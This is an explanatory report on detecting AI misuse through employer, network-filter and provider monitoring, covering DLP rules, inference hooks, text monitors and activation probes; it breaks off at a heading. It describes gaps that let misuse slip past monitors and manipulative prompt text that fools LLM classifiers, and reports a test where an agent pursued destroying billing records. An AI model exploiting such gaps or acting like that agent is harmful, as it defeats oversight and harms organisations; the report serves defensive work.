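# Detecting misuse of AI through employer, network and provider monitoring

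## What happens to a prompt, and who can inspect it

Misuse of an AI system means using it to harm other people or to break the law, an employer's rules or the rules of the company behind the AI. Monitoring for misuse means inspecting prompts (the text and files that people send to the system) and responses. Employers inspect what their staff send. Security vendors inspect traffic on an employer's behalf, with software on staff laptops or a filter on the company network. The provider, which is the company that runs the model, inspects what arrives at its servers. The points where these parties can read a prompt or response are called the employer, network and provider monitoring layers.

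Employers mostly bought their monitoring tools to stop confidential data from leaving, and providers built theirs to enforce their own usage policies. Because nobody designed these layers as one system, it is not obvious what each adds to the others or what all of them miss. Anyone who has to set up such monitoring, or decide whether it is enough, needs to know both.

### From the keyboard to the model and back

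Suppose an employee in a finance department pastes a paragraph of unpublished results into a chatbot and asks for a cleaner version. The text is readable on her laptop, and whoever administers the laptop can install software that reads it before it is sent. The administrator is the employer if the laptop belongs to the company, and normally the employee herself if it is her own.

When an employee submits a prompt, the browser encrypts the request with TLS, the protocol used by "https" web addresses. The company network can usually see which site she is contacting, but not what she wrote. Cloudflare, a network-security company, sells a filter called Gateway through which employers route their staff's web traffic. According to Cloudflare's *TLS decryption*, without decryption Gateway cannot see a request's full address, its headers or its body, which contains the prompt.

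An employer can make encrypted prompts readable to a network filter by installing a certificate on its devices that makes them trust the filter. The filter then decrypts each request, inspects it and encrypts it again before sending it on. This makes the text readable at a second point, which the employer configures and the filter's vendor operates. The resulting records can be detailed. *Protecting GenAI access using application control*, a guide from the firewall maker Fortinet, lists separate log fields for the AI user, the model and the prompt.

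The filter cannot read traffic from many apps because they accept only certificates specified in advance and reject the filter's. This practice is called certificate pinning, and Cloudflare says that most mobile apps use it. Employers usually exempt these apps from inspection, so they can't log the apps' requests or check them for confidential data. An employee who switches from the chatbot's website to its phone app may therefore no longer be monitored at the network layer, even on the company wifi.

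Encryption in transit ends at the edge of the provider's network, on machines that may belong to another company. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses Cloudflare to decrypt requests to its US and EU regional addresses. Cloudflare can therefore handle the same prompt twice, once for the employer and once for OpenAI. The model needs readable text, so the provider can run automated checks on the prompt and response as they pass through, and it can keep copies. By default OpenAI keeps an abuse monitoring log of prompts, responses and the results of its automated checks for up to 30 days, though some customers can arrange for it to keep nothing. Providers encrypt what they store. Microsoft, for example, does this by default for data that customers leave with its AI service. Encryption protects the data if someone steals the disks, but a provider that holds the keys can still read its own records.

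The response then returns by the same route. It leaves the provider encrypted and is readable on the employee's screen, and also at the company's filter if the employer decrypts traffic.

### Five ways in

How much the employer and the provider can do along that route depends on how the user reached the model.

An employer has no administrative access to a **personal account** that an employee opened herself. According to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, the user controls a personal workspace unless a company's Enterprise or Edu workspace has verified or claimed it. The employer can read prompts from a personal account only on the device or the network. Using a personal account for work without the employer's approval is a common form of unsanctioned AI use, or shadow AI. ChatGPT lets people stay signed in to a work account and a personal one at the same time, so an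 employee may be able to switch between them with one click. Owners of Enterprise workspaces can turn that feature off.

A **managed account** is one that the employer pays for and administers. Its administrators may be able to read, export and delete prompts, files and outputs. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, lets the customer's top administrator request exports that may contain employees' conversations and uploaded files. For routine monitoring, the employer uses a feed of records. Anthropic's audit logs record who did what and when but contain no prompts, while its Compliance API includes the conversations. Anthropic also offers inference hooks, which send each prompt to a server run by the employer's security team or its vendor, where it is allowed or denied before the model answers.

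Employers that can read their employees' prompts do not necessarily do so, and Anthropic's training material for administrators warns that "a record no one reviews isn't actually a control". *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Microsoft's compliance software audits every interaction with its Copilot assistant and copies prompts and answers into a hidden folder in the employee's own mailbox. It also reports that no employer has yet been shown to have disciplined anyone for what they typed into such a tool.

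An **API key** is a secret string that a program sends with each request in place of a login. The company's own software writes the prompts without a chat window, sometimes on behalf of thousands of customers, and the employer has whatever records that software keeps. The provider can tell which key made a request but often not which person was behind it, which matters a good deal if someone steals the key.

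Many businesses buy access to a model through a cloud platform that resells it, and who can read their prompts depends on the product. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own Azure environment, does the filtering, abuse monitoring and human review itself, and states that prompts are not available to OpenAI. For Claude on the same Microsoft service, Anthropic processes the prompts on infrastructure it manages, while Microsoft handles identity and billing. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* specifies that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, keeps all traffic to two of Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days by default. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only what an automated classifier has flagged. In both cases AWS stores and processes the text and does not share it with the model's developer. Anthropic set the 30-day rule for the Claude models, though, and its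 *Covered Models* applies that rule on every platform that sells them.

An **AI agent** is a model that carries out a task in steps by using tools, for example to open files, run commands or query other services. Much of the text it reads comes from files, web pages and the results of earlier steps rather than from a person typing. An agent can also call on outside services, known as MCP servers after the protocol that connects them, and OpenAI notes that data sent to one falls under that third party's retention policy. Employers can easily end up with a less complete record of agents than of chats. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, exports operational data that by default leaves out prompts, responses and tool inputs. Anthropic captures transcripts of Cowork sessions on employees' own machines only while the customer has the Compliance API switched on, and an employer that switches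 it on later cannot recover transcripts of earlier sessions.

### Four kinds of misuse

*An employee leaks company data.* The finance employee above may have already done this, if her employer forbids putting unpublished results into outside tools. The Mozilla Foundation cites Samsung and Amazon as examples of companies that found their secrets had ended up with OpenAI. Employees who do this usually mean no harm. They are breaking their employer's rule, and pasting the same data into an approved managed account might be fine.

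*An employee uses the tool to harm outsiders.* Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) traces a network of about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The operation used Claude to write articles and to rewrite real journalism with a political slant, and it switched sides depending on who was paying. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages before Anthropic removed the account, though it seems to have attracted little attention from real readers. The operation broke Anthropic's rules, but it was apparently the firm's business, so anyone monitoring for the employer would have had nobody to report it to.

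*An outsider uses stolen company credentials.* In another case Anthropic describes, hackers linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole an API key during a break-in and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Stolen keys give attackers computing power at someone else's expense and make their activity appear to come from the key's rightful owner. Thieves also resell the access. Unit 42, the incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which thieves connected exposed credentials to a gray-market reseller within minutes, and the bill reached nearly a million dollars before anyone contained the misuse.

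The employer's ordinary monitoring is unlikely to catch someone using a stolen API key, because the thief's prompts go straight from the thief's machine to the provider and never touch the company's laptops or network. The provider receives those prompts mixed in with the customer's legitimate requests, but it can still detect the misuse. Microsoft, for example, found that someone was using a customer's stolen key to make sexualised images of celebrities, revoked the key, and later sued the group behind the misuse.

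*A criminal with no employer uses a consumer account.* No company's security team monitors his prompts, so only the provider is in a position to read them. Such users may not look like professionals. Anthropic identified two undergraduates at a university in Hunan as members of a group that targeted roughly fifty organisations. One of them was interviewing for a job in offensive security at the time.

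People move between these categories. A Russian-speaking criminal in the same set of cases began with his own keys and switched to a victim's as soon as he stole them. The provider would have seen a suspicious user's activity fall and a respectable customer's activity rise.

### What each side is looking for

Employers mostly watch for leaks, and the products sold to them reflect this. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes feeding workplace conversations into three sorts of tool: software that gathers evidence for lawsuits, security systems that collect alerts, and data loss prevention (DLP) software, which looks for confidential data leaving an organisation and warns, redacts or blocks. Cloudflare's *Monitor prompts and responses* describes monitoring that shows which AI tools staff use, how they use them and what information they share. None of this is aimed at users who are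 harming people outside the company. Zscaler, another network-security vendor, does advertise the detection of attempts to generate harmful content with Copilot, but its marketing example is a financial forecast being sent from the chief financial officer's laptop to ChatGPT.

Providers and employers look for different kinds of misuse. The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report cover seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (here, illicitly using a model's outputs to train a rival). None of these areas covers an employee pasting her own company's figures into a chat, which a provider probably couldn't identify as misuse because it looks like ordinary office work. Only the employer knows that the figures are unpublished, or that it never approved the tool.

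A provider can compare requests across all the accounts it serves, while an employer sees only its own company's traffic. Anthropic says it retains data on its most capable models because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. A provider can also see someone drafting fake news articles, but Anthropic says it loses visibility into an influence operation once the operation goes live. It then relies on outside researchers, industry data and public reporting to learn what happened.

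### Four numbers for judging a monitor

Any monitor, whoever runs it, misses some misuse and flags some harmless activity. The counts below are invented and describe a monitor that checks 10,000 conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

- **Base rate** is how common misuse is in the activity under watch: 100 in 10,000, or 1%.
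- **Recall** is the share of real misuse that the monitor flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of harmless activity that it wrongly flags: 198 of 9,900, or 2%.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that turn out to be real misuse: 80 of 278, or about 29%.

Even when a monitor wrongly flags only 2% of harmless conversations, seven out of ten of its flags are mistakes, because harmless conversations are so much more common than misuse. If misuse were rarer, an even larger share of the same monitor's flags would be mistakes.

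Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. This count may include more than misuse, because bans can follow from breaches of the usage policy, the terms of service or the rules on supported countries. A person who signed up from an unsupported country may count the same as a fraudster. Users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, which gives a rough minimum for the number of mistaken bans. These figures don't give precision, since most banned users never appealed. Recall is even harder to calculate, because it depends on how much misuse went unflagged, which a count of bans doesn't show.

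## Setting up monitoring inside the organisation and on its network

An employer that wants to know how its staff use AI would normally start with the accounts it pays for, because the AI company can supply the records and there is nothing to install. To monitor personal accounts, it needs software in the browser or on the laptop, or a network filter that decrypts web traffic, and all of these work only on devices it controls. Whether the employer may lawfully read what it collects varies by country.

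### Managed accounts

When auditing is on, Microsoft's log of Copilot interactions records the user, the time, the application and the files that Copilot opened to produce each answer. It includes those files' sensitivity labels, which are tags such as "Confidential" that an employer attaches to documents. It also marks jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around the model's safety rules. Microsoft's sample entry shows only an ID number for each message, not its text. An investigator can read the prompts and responses in another part of Purview, Microsoft's compliance software.

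By default, Microsoft keeps this audit log for 180 days. The employer sets a separate retention period for the copies of conversations in employees' mailboxes, according to Microsoft's *Apply retention policies to Copilot prompts and responses*. Investigators who start eight months after the event may therefore find the conversation but not its log entry.

SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's compliance interface for ChatGPT Enterprise supplies time-stamped conversations, uploaded files, the configuration of custom chatbots and the "memories" that ChatGPT stores about users. *ChatGPT Enterprise Documentation*, by the security vendor Cyberhaven, describes a connector that uses this interface to scan transcripts and attachments for sensitive data, including data that ChatGPT generated. Enkrypt AI, which sells a similar integration, warns that the integration does not cover applications that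 a customer's developers build on OpenAI's API, because that traffic does not appear in the ChatGPT Enterprise logs.

Anthropic's Compliance API makes an event available within a minute. *Design your compliance integration* explains how to match events with a company's other security logs by employee ID, network address and a description of the browser or app. If a Claude session matches no company laptop or VPN connection, someone else may be using the account. The activity feed, like the Cowork transcripts, starts only when the customer first turns on the API.

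Only the customer's "primary owner" can turn on the interface to the Claude records, according to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*. Owners one level down can create access keys for their own part of the organisation, and ordinary administrators cannot see the settings page. Anyone with a key that has the right permissions can retrieve employees' conversations, but Anthropic logs each use of the interface, so the employer can check who has used it.

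The records also have gaps. They leave out prompts that software sends with an API key, and any use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Transcripts of agent sessions omit images. If an employee deletes a chat, the employer can see that it existed but can't retrieve its contents. An employer that needs complete records has to copy conversations into its own archive as they arrive.

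| Record | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Copilot audit log | 180 days by default |
| Microsoft's audit log for other companies' AI apps | 180 days |
| Claude activity feed | 6 years |
| Claude chats and files | Indefinitely by default, or a period of at least 30 days that the employer chooses. Users can delete them sooner |
| Claude Code and Cowork sessions on employees' machines | 6 years by default, or the employer's chosen period |

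An employer reads all of these records after the fact. To stop a prompt to Claude before the model receives it, the employer can use the inference hooks described earlier, which Anthropic released in beta in August 2026. The employer's server receives the conversation so far, including text extracted from attachments, and by default has five seconds to allow or deny the request. If the server crashes or answers too slowly, the employer can choose to have the request blocked, which may stop everyone's work, or let through uninspected, according to Anthropic's *Inference hooks*.

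Hooks run on Anthropic's servers, so they cover the Claude phone app, whose traffic a network filter usually can't decrypt. They don't inspect images, so a screenshot of a confidential document gets through. They also don't cover requests made with an API key or through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, and they don't prevent an employee whose request is refused from pasting the same text into her personal account.

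### Software in the browser and on the laptop

Software on an employee's computer can read a prompt before it is encrypted, regardless of who owns the AI account. Microsoft (2025) announced DLP checks built into Edge for Business, its browser for companies. The checks cover text typed into web pages and prompts sent to AI apps, starting with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek. In other browsers, an extension with permission to read the page and its text box can do a similar job.

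The Microsoft audit log that records Copilot activity can also record prompts that staff send to other companies' AI apps through a managed browser. The employer has to turn this on, and Microsoft charges by the number of records. Retention rules can cover the text of these prompts only if the employer has set up a Microsoft collection policy that captures it. Without that policy, an employer might easily have a log showing that someone used DeepSeek, and when, but no way to find out what they used it for.

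Browser monitoring misses an employee who switches to another browser or a desktop app, unless the employer has blocked those alternatives. Software that runs on the device can fill part of this gap. Microsoft's version, Endpoint DLP, checks files that employees upload and text that they paste into the browser. Microsoft presents the Edge feature as a complement to Endpoint DLP for text that employees type.

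Coding agents need a different approach, because programmers often run them from a command line without a browser. Some of these agents let the employer attach a hook, a small program that runs on the laptop each time someone submits a prompt. Park, Kim and Shim (2026) built PolicyGuard, a DLP system that uses such a hook. The hook intercepts the prompt and sends it to a separate language model, which applies a written company policy and returns a verdict of allow, block or review. If the check fails for any reason, PolicyGuard blocks the prompt, on the grounds that a leak is irreversible and a false alarm only inconveniences the developer.

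Software on a work laptop can do little about someone who photographs the screen with her own phone and uploads the picture to a chatbot from that phone.

### Decrypting traffic on the network

A network filter can do a certain amount without decrypting anything. It can still apply rules based on who the user is, the state of her device and the domain she is contacting, as Cloudflare's *Enable TLS decryption (optional)* sets out. That is enough to block a chatbot altogether or to count who visits it. To test the prompt, the filter has to decrypt it, and the process goes roughly like this:

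1. The employer installs the vendor's certificate on each device.
2. The employee's request goes to the vendor's proxy, which decrypts it. Cloudflare does this in its own data centres and says it holds the decrypted request only in memory.
3. The proxy identifies the AI service and what the employee is doing with it. AI companies rarely document the private interfaces that their websites use, so the vendor has to work out which requests do what. In Cloudflare's *Beyond the ban* (2025), the example is a request that the proxy matches first to ChatGPT and then to an action called SendPrompt. An employer can then forbid one action, such as sharing a conversation publicly, without blocking the whole site.
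4. The proxy matches the request to an employee and, if it can, to an AI account.
5. It extracts the prompt and tests it against the employer's rules. Cloudflare also extracts the response, which ChatGPT sends in fragments that the proxy has to reassemble, and a conversation ID that lets an investigator find the rest of the exchange.
6. If the rules allow the prompt, the proxy encrypts it again and sends it on.

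The fourth step is harder when an employee has both a work account and a personal account with the same chatbot. A filter can usually link a request to a member of staff, and Cloudflare lets employers write rules for groups of staff, so that HR may ask a chatbot for personal data while engineers may not. But to tell an employee's two accounts apart, the filter has to find something in the decrypted request that identifies the account or workspace. If it can't, the employer has to apply the same rule to both accounts, and will either block legitimate work or allow too much.

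Cloudflare can encrypt prompts and responses with a key that the customer supplies before logging them. Only people at the employer who hold the matching private key can read the logs, and Cloudflare says its own staff can't. This protects employees from snooping by the vendor, but losing the private key could make the logs useless in an investigation.

Network monitoring may miss AI use on personal laptops. A personal laptop does not trust the company's certificate unless someone installs it, and its traffic may never reach the filter, for instance when the employee works from home. Some staff install the company's network software on their own devices. In that case, Cloudflare suggests inspecting only traffic to destinations the employer specifies, which would normally leave out the employee's personal chatbot.

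Apps that accept only their own certificates are the other large gap, and the employer may not notice it. The network-security vendor Versa Networks automatically skips decryption for a list of well-known apps, even when the customer has written a rule that requires it. An administrator who reads only the rules could reasonably believe the filter was inspecting that traffic. Versa demonstrates this with WhatsApp on an Android phone. Another vendor, Cato Networks, does not support decryption on Android devices.

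Even when decryption works, the vendor may not recognise the AI service. Cloudflare's prompt classification covers only ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity. If an employee uses another chatbot, Cloudflare's more general DLP rules can still look for a card number in the traffic, but the rules that depend on understanding the prompt don't apply.

Software that the company writes itself is easier to monitor, because developers can route its requests to the AI service through a gateway. Cloudflare sells one that applies the same DLP rules and needs no decryption at a separate filter, because the program sends its requests directly to the gateway. This covers some of the API traffic that managed-account logs miss, but not requests from developers who don't use the gateway or from someone who has stolen the API key.

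### The rules that test a prompt

The simplest rules match text with a predictable format. A payment card number has a known length and prefix, and some of OpenAI's API keys begin with "sk-proj-". Cloudflare's *Predefined detection entries* lists more than 140 built-in detections, most of them for identifiers like these, including Uruguayan identity cards. Such rules take little computing power and behave predictably, but as Park and colleagues point out, they cannot distinguish a live access key from a made-up one in a tutorial.

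An employer can make detection more specific by uploading its own data. Cloudflare's *Configure detection entries* describes a feature called Exact Data Match, which takes a spreadsheet of data such as customer names and account numbers. Cloudflare converts each value into a hash, a code that is easy to compute from the value but hard to reverse, and looks for the same hashes in employees' traffic. A match means that the prompt contains a real customer's details, not just text that resembles them. The employer can't edit an uploaded dataset and has to replace it, so customers who joined since the last upload are not protected. For less sensitive terms, such as project codenames, Cloudflare keeps a plain wordlist.

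For confidential documents that contain no list of values to match, the employer can upload an example, such as a standard contract, and the software computes a fingerprint of it. The employer then chooses how similar to the example a prompt must be to trigger the rule, from 0% to 100%. A low setting will catch edited versions but also flag unrelated contracts that use the same boilerplate, while a high setting will miss a document that someone has reworked.

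Sensitivity labels avoid the guesswork because a person or an earlier rule has already marked the file as confidential. They are useful when an assistant like Copilot opens the file itself, and Microsoft's log records both the label and any policy that stopped Copilot from reading the file. But because the label is attached to the file, it may well be lost when an employee pastes two paragraphs from a confidential document into a chatbot. Labels also can't help if the document was never given one.

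Language models can test for meaning, which patterns and wordlists cannot. Cloudflare simultaneously runs one model that specialises in personal information, one that looks for jailbreaks, and a general-purpose model, Llama 3 70B, for everything else. Employers can also describe a topic of their own in ordinary language. According to Cloudflare, if an employer describes confidential merger discussions, the models would catch a prompt that paraphrases the deal without naming the companies or using the word "merger".

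The weakness is that the text being checked can influence the model that checks it. Cloudflare gives the example of a prompt that contains a customer's home address and ends by claiming that this is not personal information, which could lead Llama to misclassify it. If a model fails to follow its instructions or runs out of capacity, Cloudflare looks up similar past prompts and may reuse their categories.

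The last kind of rule compares an employee's activity with her usual activity. Palo Alto Networks lists anomalous usage patterns among the signs that someone has taken over an account. A rule might flag an account manager who usually sends ten short prompts a day but uploads fifty documents one Sunday night. This could catch misuse that no single prompt would reveal. It could also flag someone working to meet a Monday deadline, so it is probably better for choosing what a person should review than for blocking activity automatically.

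### A pasted customer file

Suppose an account manager copies 300 rows of customer names, email addresses and account numbers from a spreadsheet. She pastes them into ChatGPT in the browser on her work laptop and asks which customers to call first. Her employer decrypts web traffic and uploaded its customer list last month.

The filter recognises a ChatGPT prompt and extracts the text. The rule for email addresses matches 300 times, but it would also match addresses in a pasted email thread. The exact-match rule provides better evidence, because hundreds of values in the prompt are also in the customer list. A language model would probably classify the prompt as customer data too. Together these checks leave little doubt about what she pasted, but none of them can determine whether she was allowed to paste it.

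The employer decides in advance what happens next. It might show her a warning and let her continue, which suits a workplace where staff have good reasons to use customer data and mostly need reminding which tool to use. It might block the prompt, so that the data never reaches OpenAI. Or it might allow the prompt and open a case for an analyst, who would later decrypt the log, use the conversation ID to see whether she had pasted other files, and check which account she was using. If it was the company's managed account, there may be nothing wrong.

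Most such cases seem to end mildly. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), an interview study of people who work in critical infrastructure, found that the incidents they reported most often involved employees uploading company material to public AI tools. Monitoring or DLP software had detected the incidents, and none involved malicious or intentional data theft. Several organisations treated them as a reason for more training. These are only the incidents that the organisations detected, though, and someone stealing data on purpose would presumably try harder to avoid the software.

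If she had used the company's Claude account instead, with inference hooks on, the security server could have denied the prompt and shown her the reason. It could not have removed the account numbers and let the question through, because hooks don't support redaction. Her next question might also have been denied, even if it was harmless. Claude sends the whole conversation each time, including the message with the customer rows, so a server that checks all of it would keep denying her prompts until she edited that message or started a new chat.

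Small changes to the example would defeat most of these rules. A photograph of the spreadsheet contains no text for Anthropic's hooks to pass on. If she summarised the file in her own words, the exact-match rule would miss the summary, and only a language model would have much chance of recognising it.

### Why a request for help with fraud can pass

Suppose another employee at the same company asks ChatGPT to write a text message that appears to come from a bank's security team and urges the reader to move their savings to a "safe" account. He plans to send it to strangers.

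His prompt contains no card number or customer's name, doesn't resemble any company document, and has no attached file that could carry a label. Cloudflare's eight built-in topics for AI prompts don't include fraud either. Five concern data in the prompt, such as source code or financial information. The other three concern what the user wants, but cover only malicious code, jailbreaks and requests for personal details about individuals. Park and colleagues wrote a similar policy for PolicyGuard. Its categories cover secrets, personal data, confidential material and attempts to manipulate the classifier, and its instructions are to allow a prompt when no category applies. If the employer uses only rules like these, the software works as designed and lets the request through.

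Cloudflare has allowed custom topics since June 2026, so an employer could write one for scam messages. Microsoft's Communication Compliance tool looks for inappropriate behaviour in prompts, including prompts to other companies' AI apps in the browser. Other products are built to screen prompts for harmful requests, but *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark of such products, reports that individual systems have blind spots for certain categories of harm.

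All of these require the employer to anticipate the misuse and decide that it is worth looking for. They also produce false alarms. A bank's fraud-awareness team, for example, may ask for realistic scam messages every week. If the employee's job is to write customer messages, comparing his activity with his usual behaviour won't reveal much, because he would be expected to write another text message. The provider looks for fraud with its own classifiers, and in this example it is more likely than the employer to notice.

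### What a security vendor can see across its customers

A vendor that filters traffic for thousands of employers can notice that staff at many companies have begun visiting a new AI site before most of those companies have heard of it. When OpenAI changes how ChatGPT's website sends prompts, the vendor can work out the new format once and update the filter for every customer.

An organisation can also track one employee across AI services. Anthropic designed its hooks so that a customer can send Claude prompts to the same security server that the customer's other tools use, and *Inference hooks* (2026) names Netskope, Palo Alto Networks, Proofpoint and Zscaler as vendors whose servers would work. A vendor that also filters the company's web traffic could see that Claude refused an employee's prompt and that the employee tried the same text in ChatGPT two minutes later. Neither Anthropic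 nor OpenAI would see both attempts.

Comparing prompts between employers is harder, at least in Cloudflare's design. Cloudflare encrypts each customer's prompt log with that customer's key. It also uses past prompts as a fallback for its classifiers, but stores them as anonymised numerical summaries in a separate index for each customer. If a fraudster used hijacked accounts at two companies to work on the same scam, these records would not help Cloudflare connect the two. Customers have good reason to want this separation, since a vendor that could search everyone's prompts would be a serious risk to their secrets. Other vendors may separate customers' data differently, so an employer should ask before signing a contract.

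### How well the tools work

Vendors say their tools are accurate but publish few figures. Cloudflare claims that combining several models achieves "higher overall recall without compromising precision", but gives no figure for either.

No independent lab seems to have published scores for how well commercial DLP products catch confidential data in prompts, but two have published test plans. NSS Labs has a method for testing products that protect AI systems, and will measure data theft prevention and the accuracy of policy enforcement, among other things. SecureIQLab (2026) has a test plan for AI security products generally and aimed to have results in time for Black Hat USA 2026, a security conference, so some scores may already exist. A buyer would still need to check whether the lab tested ordinary employees pasting in confidential files or attackers trying to trick a model, because a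 product could do well at one and badly at the other.

The most detailed figures come from Park and colleagues, who work at AWS and OpenAI and were testing their own system, PolicyGuard. They generated 2,000 artificial prompts, some harmless and some containing secrets, confidential information or attempts to manipulate the classifier. They wrote and adjusted the policy using one part of the set, then froze it and tested it once on 927 prompts from another part. PolicyGuard stopped 355 of the 368 prompts it should have stopped (96.5%) and wrongly blocked 3.0% of the harmless ones.

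These results depended largely on the policy and the model. With a one-line instruction instead of the policy, the same model caught only 60%. With the full policy but a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, the system caught 64% and wrongly blocked almost 15% of harmless prompts. The range of 86.4–96.5% in the paper's abstract covers four other models.

PolicyGuard missed prompts that referred to a secret without containing it, such as an instruction to use the production key from the company's vault. It also missed business data with no confidentiality marking. It wrongly blocked people who asked how to replace an API key, which careful developers should ask. The most useful single addition to the policy was a rule about Korean words for "confidential". An employer whose staff work in several languages would probably need to list the markings they use in each language.

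These results probably overstate how well the system would work in practice. About 40% of the test prompts should have been blocked, and the share in a real company would be far lower. If one prompt in a thousand were sensitive, the same error rates would produce about 31 wrong blocks for every correct one. Park and colleagues also didn't test the system against someone who knew the policy and was trying to get around it. They used artificial prompts because companies don't release real ones to researchers, for the same privacy reasons that make them want DLP. Independent testers will have this problem too.

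An employer can learn more from its own traffic. Anthropic's hooks have a shadow mode, in which the server returns verdicts but no prompts are blocked, and a reviewer can count the mistakes in those verdicts. To find out what the rules miss, the employer has to read a sample of the prompts they allowed, or submit test prompts and see how many get through.

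## How providers detect and investigate misuse

The scam text message that passed the employer's filter next reaches the provider, which can check who opens an account, test the prompt and response while the model is answering, and search stored conversations afterwards. If something looks wrong, it can look for related accounts and pass the case to an investigator. The provider may then warn or ban the user, or strengthen its safeguards.

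### Sign-up and payment

Providers block some people from using their services at all. OpenAI, for example, doesn't allow access from China or Russia. Providers can also try to stop banned users from returning. When OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, it also blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. A provider can look for returning users by comparing a new account's phone number, payment card or network address with those of banned accounts.

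Determined users get past these checks, and someone with a stolen API key doesn't need to sign up. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese groups that reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which make a user appear to be somewhere else. Anthropic describes a criminal whose bots opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, using paid services to solve CAPTCHA puzzles and automated steps to pass identity checks. AI companies presumably face the same methods.

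### Text monitors

A text monitor is a second language model that reads prompts and responses and scores them for harm. It applies the provider's written policy, as PolicyGuard applies an employer's. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested three text monitors at the AI company Reflection AI. They gave each one a written policy on cyber misuse and asked for a score from 0 to 100.

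The provider then chooses a threshold above which it will act. A lower threshold misses less misuse but raises more false alarms. The provider can also delay output briefly so that the monitor can check a response before the user sees it, or an agent's command before it runs.

Text monitors are flexible because the provider can change the policy by editing the instructions, but they are expensive to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service. Monitoring agents is even more expensive because they may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and each check adds cost and delay.

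### Activation probes

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. As it processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent information the model has computed about the text so far. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to compute a harm score.

To build one, the provider does roughly the following:

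1. It collects conversations and labels them harmful or harmless.
2. It runs them through the model and saves the activations from one or more layers.
3. It trains the probe to give high scores to the harmful examples and low scores to the harmless ones. The model itself doesn't change.
4. It attaches the probe to the live model and sets a threshold, as with a text monitor.

The simplest version is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

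score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1. This takes far less arithmetic than running a language model. The probe can be so simple because the model has already interpreted the text.

A probe scores each token, so it has to combine thousands of scores for a long prompt. If it takes the average, one harmful request inside a large body of ordinary code barely changes the result. Kramár and colleagues hid attacks in very long prompts, and a linear probe that used the average missed 99% of them. Taking the highest score solves that problem, but a single odd token can then cause a false alarm. One probe of this kind flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. As a compromise, the researchers selected a design that takes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and uses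 the highest of those averages. Google has since put misuse probes into the public version of Gemini.

Reflection AI's probe updates a running summary of the conversation at every token, so its score depends on earlier messages as well as the current one. Alfano and colleagues trained it on conversations with a label for each passage rather than a single label for the whole conversation. This lets the score rise when someone makes a harmful request and fall again when the model refuses, which is useful because a provider has no reason to block a refusal.

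In one artificial test conversation, a user told an agent to destroy a company's billing records and presented the job as routine offboarding. The probe flagged the request, and later the agent's reasoning and command. A text monitor using the model Kimi K3 flagged none of these.

### Cost, speed and context

The probe adds little computation because the model already computes the activations to answer. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a text monitor. Reflection AI's probe has about 350,000 trainable parameters, while Beam, the model it monitors, has about 500 billion.

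Using a probe still takes some computing power. Alfano and colleagues ran Beam on four graphics chips for 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared those chips, Beam produced 4.8% less text, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When they ran the probe on a separate fifth chip, Beam's output fell by only 0.6%. But output per chip then fell by about a fifth, so sharing may well be more efficient.

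| | Text monitor | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The words of the conversation | The model's internal numbers |
| Cost | Up to about as much as the original answer | A tiny fraction of that |
| Speed | Usually scores a completed message or passage | Scores every token as the model processes it |
| Context | Whatever text the provider supplies, up to an input limit | Can draw on everything the model has read, but may fail on inputs longer than its training examples |
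| Changing the policy | Edit the instructions | Usually label new examples and retrain |
| Who can use it | Anyone who has the text | Whoever runs the model |

In Reflection AI's tests, the probe was better at locating harmful passages in long agent sessions, while the text monitors were better at judging isolated requests when the provider could tolerate few false alarms. The comparison slightly favours the probe because Alfano and colleagues had trained it on about a million labelled passages of this kind, whereas the text monitors were general-purpose models working from a prompt.

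Providers can combine a probe with a text monitor. The probe checks everything and decides the clear cases, and the text monitor checks the uncertain ones. In the Google tests, a combined system that sent 8% of cases to a text monitor made fewer errors than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. The combination helps much less against someone who keeps rewording a request until it gets through. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of such attacks.

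When a monitor flags a request, the provider can refuse it or hand it to a weaker model. Anthropic's Fable model hands flagged cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The law firm found in its own testing that routine work by legitimate security professionals set off the safeguards. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets people who defend systems keep using its models for work that could also help an attacker.

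### Why only the company running the model can use a probe

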